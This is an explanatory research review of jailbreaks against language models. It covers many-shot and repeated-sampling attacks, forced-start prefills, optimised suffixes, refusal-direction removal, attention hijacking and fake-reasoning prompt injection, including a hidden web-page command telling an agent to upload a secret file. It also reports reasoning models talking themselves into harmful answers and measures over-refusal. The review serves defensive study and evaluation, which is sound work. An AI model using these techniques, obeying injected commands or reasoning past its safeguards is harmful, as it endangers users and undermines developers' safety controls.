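Reasoning models can spend more computing on a request before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computing o1-preview and o1-mini used, without training them against the attacks. In one test, they gave the models arithmetic problems along with many examples of a wrong answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Either a stretched curve or a flatter one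 would produce this result, so it doesn't settle the effort test.

Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. The many-shot attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of them in their plain form and up to 25% when they were put in the past tense, and more reasoning had no clear benefit. An automated attacker that revised its prompt after each refusal usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the responses counted as successes didn't clearly break OpenAI's rules, since the attacker had often removed the harmful intent from the request. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't answer the central question about jailbreaks.

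In the same study, 40 human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The highest level appears to have doubled the attacker's work compared with the lowest, but each average comes from only 20 successful prompts. An average also can't show whether the curve of success against attempts changed shape.

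Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if the attacker can access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when training has already made a model robust. If so, safety training could indirectly make attack success grow more slowly with effort, by making the model's later reasoning more effective.

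Model size has no consistent effect. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, so α was higher and the many-shot attack needed fewer examples, but Howe and colleagues found that larger models gained more from training on attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports that, across more than 500 pairings of attacking and target models, attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This protects a new model from attackers who use older, weaker models, but not from those who use an equally capable one.

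None of these measurements covers the leading models of 2026. The success rates in the 2024 many-shot and repeated-sampling results therefore describe only older models, and it is still unknown whether current safety training changes the slope.

### How far the curves can be trusted

A power law fitted over a limited range may not hold beyond it. Hughes and colleagues predicted success at 10,000 attempts fairly well from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. But in Biroli's tests on Qwen models, the local exponent for the share of requests still refused rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts therefore makes a model look safer than it is. Depending on the model and grader, such estimates of the share still refused were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

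Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve at high levels of effort. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that with an optimised suffix, the share of requests a small Llama model still refused fell exponentially. A stronger OpenAI model still followed the slower power law under attack. They think a strong attack on a weak model leaves no request almost perfectly safe. Biroli attributes exponential falls to small test sets, because eventually only the hardest request is left, and its chance of survival always falls exponentially. His own data show this exponential fall, which began sooner in smaller subsets of his requests.

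Success might also level off as effort increases. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran measured the computing used by four kinds of attack and fitted a curve in which success approaches an upper limit. Such a limit would count against the view that only the effort a jailbreak takes can change, but only if it held for several kinds of attack, since one method can stop improving while another still works.

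### When a higher starting cost is enough

Attackers have limited effort, so a fix that only raises C may be adequate in practice. If each example takes 250 tokens, doubling C in the illustrative case lengthens the prompt needed from 16,000 tokens to 64,000, which stops the attack if the model accepts only 32,000. Halving α instead would lengthen it to about a million. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher C might suffice for models with a limited context. But that limit tends to rise, and they note that it went from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million over 2023.

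Monitoring can limit repeated attempts, since thousands of scrambled versions of one request are easy to notice. But it has to act quickly, because in Hughes and colleagues' tests, 53% to 71% of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 attempts.

Combining attacks is a more serious threat to this kind of protection. When Hughes and colleagues combined repeated attempts with a many-shot prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of attempts needed for 74% success fell from 6,000 to 274. That reduction would have cancelled out a fix that made repeated sampling take 20 times as many attempts.

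Raising the initial effort an attack requires is therefore a reasonable fix for a company that limits prompt length, watches for repetition and has tested the attack in combination with other known jailbreaks. It helps much less with an open model, because no one monitors people running their own copies, and they can make as many attempts as their computers allow.

### What a developer should publish

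A single success rate before and after a fix isn't enough for the effort test. Feng and colleagues give an example with GPT-4.1-mini, where random alterations did worse than a rival attack with one attempt but better with 15. To let outsiders run the test on a new jailbreak, the developer should publish the following, none of which requires releasing the prompt:

- **Success counts for each request at several levels of effort**, before and after the fix, with the same requests, grader and reasoning setting. The levels should extend well beyond any prompt length or number of attempts used in making the fix.
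- **Results from a fixed number of attempts.** *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success, which makes the slope harder to estimate.
- **The number of different answers among the attempts.** *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the typical number of distinct answers per request by N. If the model keeps giving the same answer, 1,000 attempts may be worth little more than one.
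- **The grader's error rate on refusals.** A grader that wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000 would make 63% of perfectly safe requests look jailbroken after 1,000 attempts.
- **The probability of harmful answers**, where the developer can measure it. This can reveal a slope even when successes are too rare to count, and outsiders often can't obtain it for closed models.
- **The rate of over-refusal** before and after the fix.

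Anyone could then compare the effort needed for, say, 10%, 50% and 90% success before and after the fix, and check whether the fix multiplied that effort by a larger factor at the higher success rates.

The test can work with a small number of attempts per request. Feng and colleagues predicted success at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per request, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A set of 159 requests would therefore need 15,900 answers before the fix and the same number after it.

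## Whether a different training method removes a family of jailbreaks

The method test requires a family of jailbreaks that survives ordinary safety training and a different training method to try against it. The best-documented case is the forced start, in which an attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. Researchers have explained why ordinary training leaves models open to this attack, changed the training to address that cause, and measured the result. Several companies don't let customers write the start of an answer, so researchers can also compare changing the model's training with blocking the attack before it reaches the model.

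### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call this shallow safety alignment. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Safety training has to teach little beyond that opening, because a pretrained model already tends to continue an apology with a refusal. When the researchers put "I apologize, but I cannot" at the start of answers from the pretrained version, which had no safety training, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

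The researchers also compared the two versions one token at a time. For a harmful request x and a harmful answer y, they measured

D( π_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_pretrained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if both versions give the same probabilities for the k-th token, and it grows as they differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

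A shallow refusal is enough to make harmful answers rare in ordinary use. The probability of a whole harmful answer h is

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂ h₃ … | x, h₁)

and training can bring this close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. An attacker who supplies h₁ removes that factor, and the other may still be close to one. In the experiments, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers forced more tokens of the harmful answer.

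Standard training rarely affects the second factor. People who write example answers don't begin a set of bomb instructions and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces the bad start it would need to recover from. More training of the same kind would run into the same problem, which makes this gap different from a missing language or verb tense. The gap also involves competing objectives, because a refusal is an unnatural way to continue a helpful paragraph.

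Qi and colleagues also use shallow alignment to explain parts of other jailbreak families. Optimised-suffix attacks usually search for a string that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. Repeated sampling gives the model many chances to begin with something other than an apology.

### Training on recoveries

If the explanation is right, a model that practises refusing after a bad start should resist forced starts. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model further:

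1. They prepared 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. The other half, it saw the request and the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and learned to refuse from there.
3. They mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its normal behaviour.

The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five forced tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The training contained no optimised suffixes, but their success rate also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The success rate of an attack that varies the settings for picking each token fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. These improvements on attacks absent from the training are good evidence that the families share a weakness. However, shallow refusals can't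 be the whole explanation, because suffixes still succeeded about half as often as before on the first set of requests.

Training on recoveries is a borderline case, but it is closer to a change of method than to a patch. Neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such texts, which Qi and colleagues describe as not even coherent, so developers have to change how they make training data rather than collect more by the usual procedure. A supporter of the coverage view could still fairly call the recoveries one more kind of training example, because the loss is still imitation and only the point at which the refusal begins has changed.

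*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by changing preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The new training made harmful tokens less likely than the standard version did at nearly every position in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its effect was 2.7 times as strong as the standard version's, averaged over three models. The models also resisted forced starts better.

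Models may need so little retraining because they still internally distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones deep into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, then examined the model's internal state at that marker. The state clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as answers got longer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that a shallowly trained model has the information it needs to stop partway through a harmful answer but hasn't learned to use it at that point.

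Qi and colleagues report little loss of general ability. The model's score on one test of instruction-following fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and no score on the other five tests fell by more than half a point. All six tests use ordinary tasks, so they don't measure whether the model began refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The repair did not stop attackers who fine-tune the model on harmful examples. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

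### Blocking forced starts at the interface

A company that runs a model on its own servers can reject any request that includes the start of the answer. Anthropic once accepted such requests to give customers more control over the output, as Qi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in the first version of their paper. Customers could use the feature to force an answer into a particular format, for example. Anthropic removed it in Claude 4.6, according to Kien Do, a developer at the security vendor TrendAI, who tested forced starts through several providers in 2026. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service also reject them. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who regretted not offering the feature but said "it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

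The block works completely where it applies. None of Do's 420 attempts on each of three models got through, because the interface returned an error before the model saw anything. The weakness remained in the models, as results obtained by other routes show:

| Model | Route with a block | Route without a block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 420 attempts through Bedrock | 77% in an earlier study that Do cites |
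| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 420 attempts through Bedrock | Over 90% of requests, in tests by Struppek and colleagues described below |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own interface rejects forced starts | 6 of 420 attempts (1.4%) through Microsoft's Azure |

The rates in the last column are not comparable, because the studies used different requests and counted success differently. Do's figures are per attempt, and the highest was 15.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. He tried to get models to write malicious code or reveal the hidden instructions that companies give them, and at least one of the successes he shows is a one-line textbook demonstration of a web attack.

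Many of the most effective attacks in Do's tests combined a forced start with a fake earlier message in which the assistant seemed to agree to help. The usual block only requires the last message to come from the user, so it stops the forced start but may still let an attacker fake the earlier agreement.

Anyone can run an open model without such a block. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of forced start on open models from six developers, with five versions of each kind for every request. At least one version worked on almost every request for nearly all the models. Even Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the six recent models in their main comparison, failed on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

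Some of that success comes from making 115 attempts per request. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests in 115 attempts without a forced start. But the best single kind of forced start worked on at least 74% of requests in only five attempts for five of the six main models.

Blocking forced starts is a sensible fix for a company that keeps its weights private. Some customers lose a convenience, but the block causes no over-refusal. However, every service that offers the model has to enforce the block, and the block doesn't show how the model would behave without it.

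### Training on internal states

Most safety training judges a model by the text it writes. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained on the activity inside the network. They kept a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and minimised

loss = c₁ × max(0, cos(s_new, s_old)) + c₂ × ‖s_new − s_old‖

Here s_new and s_old are the internal states of the new model and the frozen copy as they process the same text. The first term applies to harmful answers and pushes the new state away from the old one until the two are unrelated. The second applies to ordinary conversations and proper refusals and keeps the two states close together. During training, c₁ shrinks and c₂ grows. After training, a model that starts on a harmful answer should break off into a refusal or nonsense. For models that already refused well, the researchers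 left the harmful requests out of the training texts and kept only the answers, so the result should not depend on how the attacker asks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, disturb the model's internal states during training. For each harmful request, a search program finds a small change to the activity in four of the network's layers that makes a harmful answer more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite the change. These changes imitate the effect of jailbreaks inside the network, so there is no need to search for actual jailbreaks.

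The table gives attack success rates before and after each method, with the recovery training for comparison. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewriting the prompt. The three teams used different requests and graders, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

| Training | Model | Forced start | Optimised suffixes | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries | Llama 2 7B | 57.0% → 4.5% | 36.5% → 18.4% | – |
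| Circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | 84.9% → 3.3% | 44.5% → 2.5% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | Llama 3 8B | 48.8% → 6.8% | 19.7% → 0.9% | 8.9% → 3.3% |

Zou and colleagues also compare circuit breakers with training against a single attack. On Mistral 7B, optimised suffixes succeeded 88.7% of the time and forced starts 95.0%. R2D2, a related model trained specifically against suffixes, cut those rates to 7.8% and 46.9%. Circuit breakers were slightly worse against suffixes, at 11.2%, but reduced forced starts to 4.9%. We would expect this pattern if R2D2 had learned to resist suffixes in particular and circuit breakers had changed something that both attacks rely on.

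Sheshadri and colleagues ran the better-controlled comparison, because they also gave the same model further refusal training without the internal disturbances. This simpler training reduced the success rate of forced-start attacks from 48.8% to 13.5%, more than four-fifths of the full method's improvement. It explicitly pushed the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals, so it could affect tokens well beyond the opening. It did not help against PAIR, whose success rate rose to 14.3%, while the full method cut it to 3.3%.

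The measured side effects were small. After latent adversarial training, Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. With circuit breakers, its conversation score fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues trained the model to keep its state the same on a set of texts that included XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. This should limit over-refusal, but it also makes XSTest a poor measure of it in their models.

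Circuit breakers did worse in later tests. The original evaluation included an attack that alters the numbers representing the input inside the model, not the words, and reported a 9.6% success rate on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) raised this to 51.7% with a better search method and starting point, then to 100% by also generating 20 answers per request. The attack requires access to the weights, and it also worked every time on three models without circuit breakers. This shows that the harmful ability was still there and that the first evaluation was too easy, but not that forced starts or other text attacks work again, although the paper mentions that other testers were finding hand-written jailbreaks.

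Latent adversarial training has known gaps as well. Sheshadri and colleagues found their Llama 3 model relatively hard to jailbreak by hand, but they still succeeded. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the method covers too few kinds of harmful behaviour, and proposes a version that draws out more varied harmful answers during training. The paper reports that this version resists jailbreaks better without refusing excessively. Coverage is still incomplete, but the gaps are now in the kinds of harmful answer, which may be easier to list than all the ways of asking for them.

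### Reasoning about the rules before answering

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason from them. This could also help against jailbreaks that force the opening words of an answer, because a refusal depends less on those words if the model decides during its reasoning. OpenAI argues that older models failed partly because they had to respond instantly.

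OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. In its safety report, OpenAI described the o1 family as its most robust models up to then. These are the developer's own results, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. The results are strong evidence that a model can improve on both measures at once, but weaker evidence that deliberative alignment was the reason.

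Struppek and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning when they attacked GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Forced starts inside the larger version's reasoning worked on only 25% of requests. When the researchers made the model skip its reasoning and forced the start of the final answer, they succeeded on at least 99%, so the reasoning evidently provided most of the protection. But it also gave attackers something new to imitate. A forced start that imitated the model's own safety assessment and concluded that the request was allowed succeeded on 92.2%.

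In other tests, models didn't always use what they had learned. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) reports that o1 did not reason about safety for every request and sometimes bypassed its safeguards because its reasoning was confused. The model also refused a harmless request that came with a clear explanation.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies small open models that learned this kind of reasoning from larger ones. The small models still gave some harmful answers, but when the researchers drew eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had led to a harmful answer got a safe one more than half the time. After a harmful answer, the model's internal state was also closer to that of the original model, before the new training. By picking the answer whose internal state was furthest from the original, the researchers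 cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of harmful requests.

They conclude that unsafe behaviour from the original model survives beneath the new reasoning. That is plausible, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because training had mainly changed how the models refuse. Any answer that isn't a refusal would tend to look more like the original model's. The loss of general ability also varied widely with the source of the reasoning. One 14-billion-parameter model lost about half its general ability after learning from a much smaller one.

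### Models that talk themselves into answering

Reasoning also gives a model a new way to fail. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models that had been trained to reason on mathematics or programming problems, with no attempt to make them less safe. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests that used no jailbreak. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. One model, asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and answered.

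These models could still recognize harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. Yong and Bach also tracked two measures of internal activity through one model's reasoning. As the model invented innocent explanations, the activity associated with harm weakened and the activity associated with compliance grew. Artificially restoring the harm-related activity brought refusals back, which is better evidence of a cause than a correlation alone.

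The headline figures need some caution because the researchers counted any answer that the grader scored 2 or higher for harm, on a scale of 1 to 5, as a success. Explicit self-persuasion appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successes, so training on mathematics and code must also have made the models more compliant in other ways.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same pattern under attack. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from a jailbreak collection and checked whether the reasoning identified the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of harmful answers came after the model had recognised the danger. This definition is broader than models arguing themselves out of a refusal. In over half of the cases, the model decided that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the rest, it reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent.

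Self-jailbreaking is a failure of reasoning training that omitted safety, and only indirectly one of deliberative alignment. Yong and Bach restored one model's refusal rates to above 95% by adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to its training, so a small patch largely fixed a severe failure, at least for plain requests.

Jailbreaks are harder to deal with. Mao and colleagues compared several kinds of reasoning-based safety training, including their own method, which finds the step where the reasoning goes wrong and rewrites it. The table shows attack success rates against Qwen3-32B and the model's average scores on mathematics, science and programming tests.

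| Safety training | Jailbreak collection | PAIR | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 35.2% | 80.4% | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 16.8% | 35.4% | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 7.3% | 10.4% | 75.0 |
| Rewriting the faulty step | 3.2% | 17.1% | 84.9 |

All three methods made both attacks succeed less often, but none stopped PAIR completely. The two older methods lowered the model's reasoning score by 9 to 11 points, whereas rewriting only the faulty step lowered it by about one. The comparison does not cover over-refusal, which matters here because many users who mention research or security are telling the truth, and a model trained to treat every innocent explanation as suspect would refuse them too.

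### What a family's disappearance shows

Recovery training, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training cut successful forced-start attacks by 86% to 96%. In each case, the researchers kept an existing model's architecture, size and pretraining. The original weakness must therefore have been mostly a structural flaw in how developers had trained the models to refuse, rather than a property of language models in general.

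This conclusion is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' theorem that some prompt will still work, since a few per cent of forced starts still worked. The conclusion applies only to the attacks that researchers tried. Qi and colleagues forced the opening words of ordinary harmful answers, while the most effective forced starts in Struppek and colleagues' tests imitated system messages or cited invented research. A model trained to recover from one kind might still fail on another, so a new training method has to pass the variant test as well.

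A family of jailbreaks can also seem to disappear when training has left the underlying flaw in place. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shows this in a model made of many smaller networks, called experts, with a router that sends each token to a few of them. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmless responses to one attack from 10% to 100%, but the share fell to 54% when the researchers forced the router to make its original choices again. Fine-tuning had mostly changed which experts processed the attack and left the vulnerable ones as they were. With a method designed to repair those experts, the share also reached 100% but fell only to 96% in the same test.

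We can conclude much less when a family of jailbreaks survives a new training method than when the method removes it. The family could survive because of the kind of model, or because the new method shares a fault with the old one. PAIR survived every method researchers tried against it here, but its success rate varied so much between methods that training clearly matters for that family too.

Even a successful method protects only the models trained with it, much as parameterised queries protected only the websites that used them. Twenty months after the first version of Qi and colleagues' paper, Struppek and colleagues reported that forced starts still worked on every open model they tested.

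## Whether different jailbreaks share one cause inside the model

Qi and colleagues' recovery training made both optimised suffixes and forced starts less effective, which suggests that the two families exploit the same weakness. In the cause test, researchers look for such a weakness directly by changing a network's internal activity and seeing which jailbreaks stop working. This requires the model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

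### The refusal direction

At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and compare the points for refused requests with those for answered ones. If the points form two separate groups, the direction from one group's average to the other's may be the signal that triggers a refusal.

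Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this idea to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters:

1. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer.
2. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful average, which gives a direction r for each layer and token position.
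3. They kept the one direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.
4. They added r to the activations, or removed it everywhere with x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂, where x is an activation and r̂ is r scaled to length one. The formula deletes the part of x that lies along r and leaves the rest alone.

When the researchers removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. The researchers could also make the removal permanent by editing the weights. This cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model and barely changed its scores on most general tests.

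The result was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6% with it. Something besides the deleted direction must have helped that model refuse. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Researchers still find usable directions in newer open models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, a 2026 paper, extracts one from Qwen3-8B and another from Llama 3.1 8B.

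The experiment also shows more about refusals than about jailbreaks. Disabling a mechanism that all refusals depend on will stop them, but that doesn't mean every jailbreak works by disabling that mechanism. To learn how jailbreaks work, researchers have to look at the activations that jailbreaks produce.

### Several directions and a separate signal for harm

Later studies found a more complicated mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to search for directions that make refusal more likely when added and that, when removed, make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones. They found cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ of a few basis directions b with no negative λ. They also found refusal directions that did not affect one another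 under intervention, which they take as evidence of several distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions inside models for 11 kinds of refusal, such as those for hate speech, missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones in similar proportions. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly ended safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

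For harmful requests, a single direction is therefore still a fair approximation of what controls refusal, but a defence that monitors only that direction could miss an attack that acts through another.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) identified a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the one for refusal. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the request. A jailbreak could therefore succeed either by hiding the harm from the model or by stopping the model from refusing a request it recognises as harmful.

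### What different jailbreaks change

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether dissimilar jailbreaks have a common effect. They used 25 jailbreak types, 352 harmful requests and four open models. For each type that succeeded often enough, they averaged the difference between the model's activations on a request with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's activations while it processed other jailbreaks that had previously succeeded.

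Subtracting a vector derived from one type of jailbreak blocked nearly all the other types. Across the four models, average jailbreak success fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. Vectors from unreadable suffixes also blocked role-play and style attacks. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request jailbroke the model 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

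This evidence for a shared cause is weaker than it looks. The study left out Base64, ROT13 and conversations over several turns, so it doesn't show whether those attacks work the same way. Its blocking test also used only harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have passed. That is a serious possibility, because Joad and colleagues found that pushing along almost any refusal-related direction raises refusals in general.

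Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery then examined whether jailbreaks work by making requests look harmless to the model. Most of the effective jailbreaks weakened the model's harmfulness signal, but the size of the drop didn't predict success. On Qwen 14B, a role-play jailbreak that reduced the signal relatively little succeeded 97% of the time.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two signals and found a different pattern for each of three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. Results on Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

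| Attack | Harm signal at the end of the prompt | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play ("Do Anything Now") | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in program code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The attacks therefore don't all work by the same mechanism. The PAIR prompts succeeded with the refusal signal present, which is also hard to reconcile with any simple account in which that signal decides the outcome. In all of the attacks, though, the model detects harm while writing the answer and continues anyway, which is roughly what Qi and colleagues' work on shallow refusals would predict.

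Chua and colleagues used this pattern to design a single repair, a form of training on internal states. For harmful requests, they minimised

loss = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

where each p measures how closely the activations align with one of the two directions, and m is the alignment they want. The loss reaches zero only when both signals are strong. They applied the same rule to the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, and the opposite rule to harmless text. Average success over four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models, and over-refusal fell slightly below its original level. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the improvement. Still, attacks with different internal patterns all became less effective after one change, which is better evidence of a common weakness than similar activations alone.

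### How optimised suffixes act

Attention is the part of a language model that carries information from one token to later ones. Arditi and colleagues did an early study of its role in suffix attacks, testing one suffix on one small Qwen model. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to roughly its level for harmless requests. The parts of the network that normally contribute most to that signal had shifted their attention from the harmful request to the suffix.

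Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this on a much larger scale. They generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful requests. They focused on the few formatting tokens that come after the user's message and immediately before the reply:

- **Blocking the path.** When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, jailbreaks that had worked almost always failed. Blocking other paths had much less effect. For most suffixes, over 60% of attacks failed even when the researchers forced the model to begin its answer by agreeing.
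- **Restoring the effect.** They copied the attention output at these tokens from successful attacks into failed ones. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.
- **Comparing suffixes.** The suffixes that worked on the most requests also tended to dominate these tokens most strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 in the most informative layer.

The first two experiments change the mechanism and measure the result, so they establish causation for this family, not just correlation. But the cause may be specific to suffixes. Hand-written jailbreaks that told the model to begin by agreeing dominated the final tokens much less, so they must rely partly on something else.

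Ben-Tov and colleagues also built a defence from this finding. They took the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the final tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their normal strength. On prompt sets that had succeeded about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores for general ability and helpfulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The prompts used existing suffixes, though, and an attacker could search for new ones with the defence switched on.

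### Models that mistake who is speaking

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, with tags marking which parts come from the developer, the user, or outside tools such as a web browser, and which are the model's own reasoning or answers. The tags are supposed to determine how much authority each part has.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker more by writing style than by the tags that mark who is speaking. To measure this, they put identical passages of neutral web text inside each of five tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. It could then estimate how strongly the model represented any token as, for example, the user's words or the model's own reasoning.

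They tried the probe on a gpt-oss-20b conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In 200 real conversations on each of four open models, text written in the style of a user scored 76% to 88% as user text even inside tags for tool output.

The researchers then exploited this confusion with an attack that adds fake reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to a harmful request. On six OpenAI models, plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. Fake reasoning succeeded on more than 80% of 313 requests to o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and on 17% to 52% of requests to three versions of GPT-5. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of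 the time).

Style mattered far more. When another model reworded the fake reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrases, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The probe had scored the fake reasoning 79% as reasoning, higher than the target model's real reasoning at 68%. After the rewording, the fake reasoning scored 29%.

The scores also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts with fake reasoning, the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and the highest-scoring group 90%. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues used web pages with a hidden command telling an AI agent to upload a secret file, and varied the text around the command. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command's score as user text increased. Simply claiming that the command came from the user raised its score.

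The rewording experiment is good evidence that style causes these attacks to succeed. The link with the internal scores is less certain. The researchers changed the text and not the activations, so some other feature of the text could affect both the score and the outcome.

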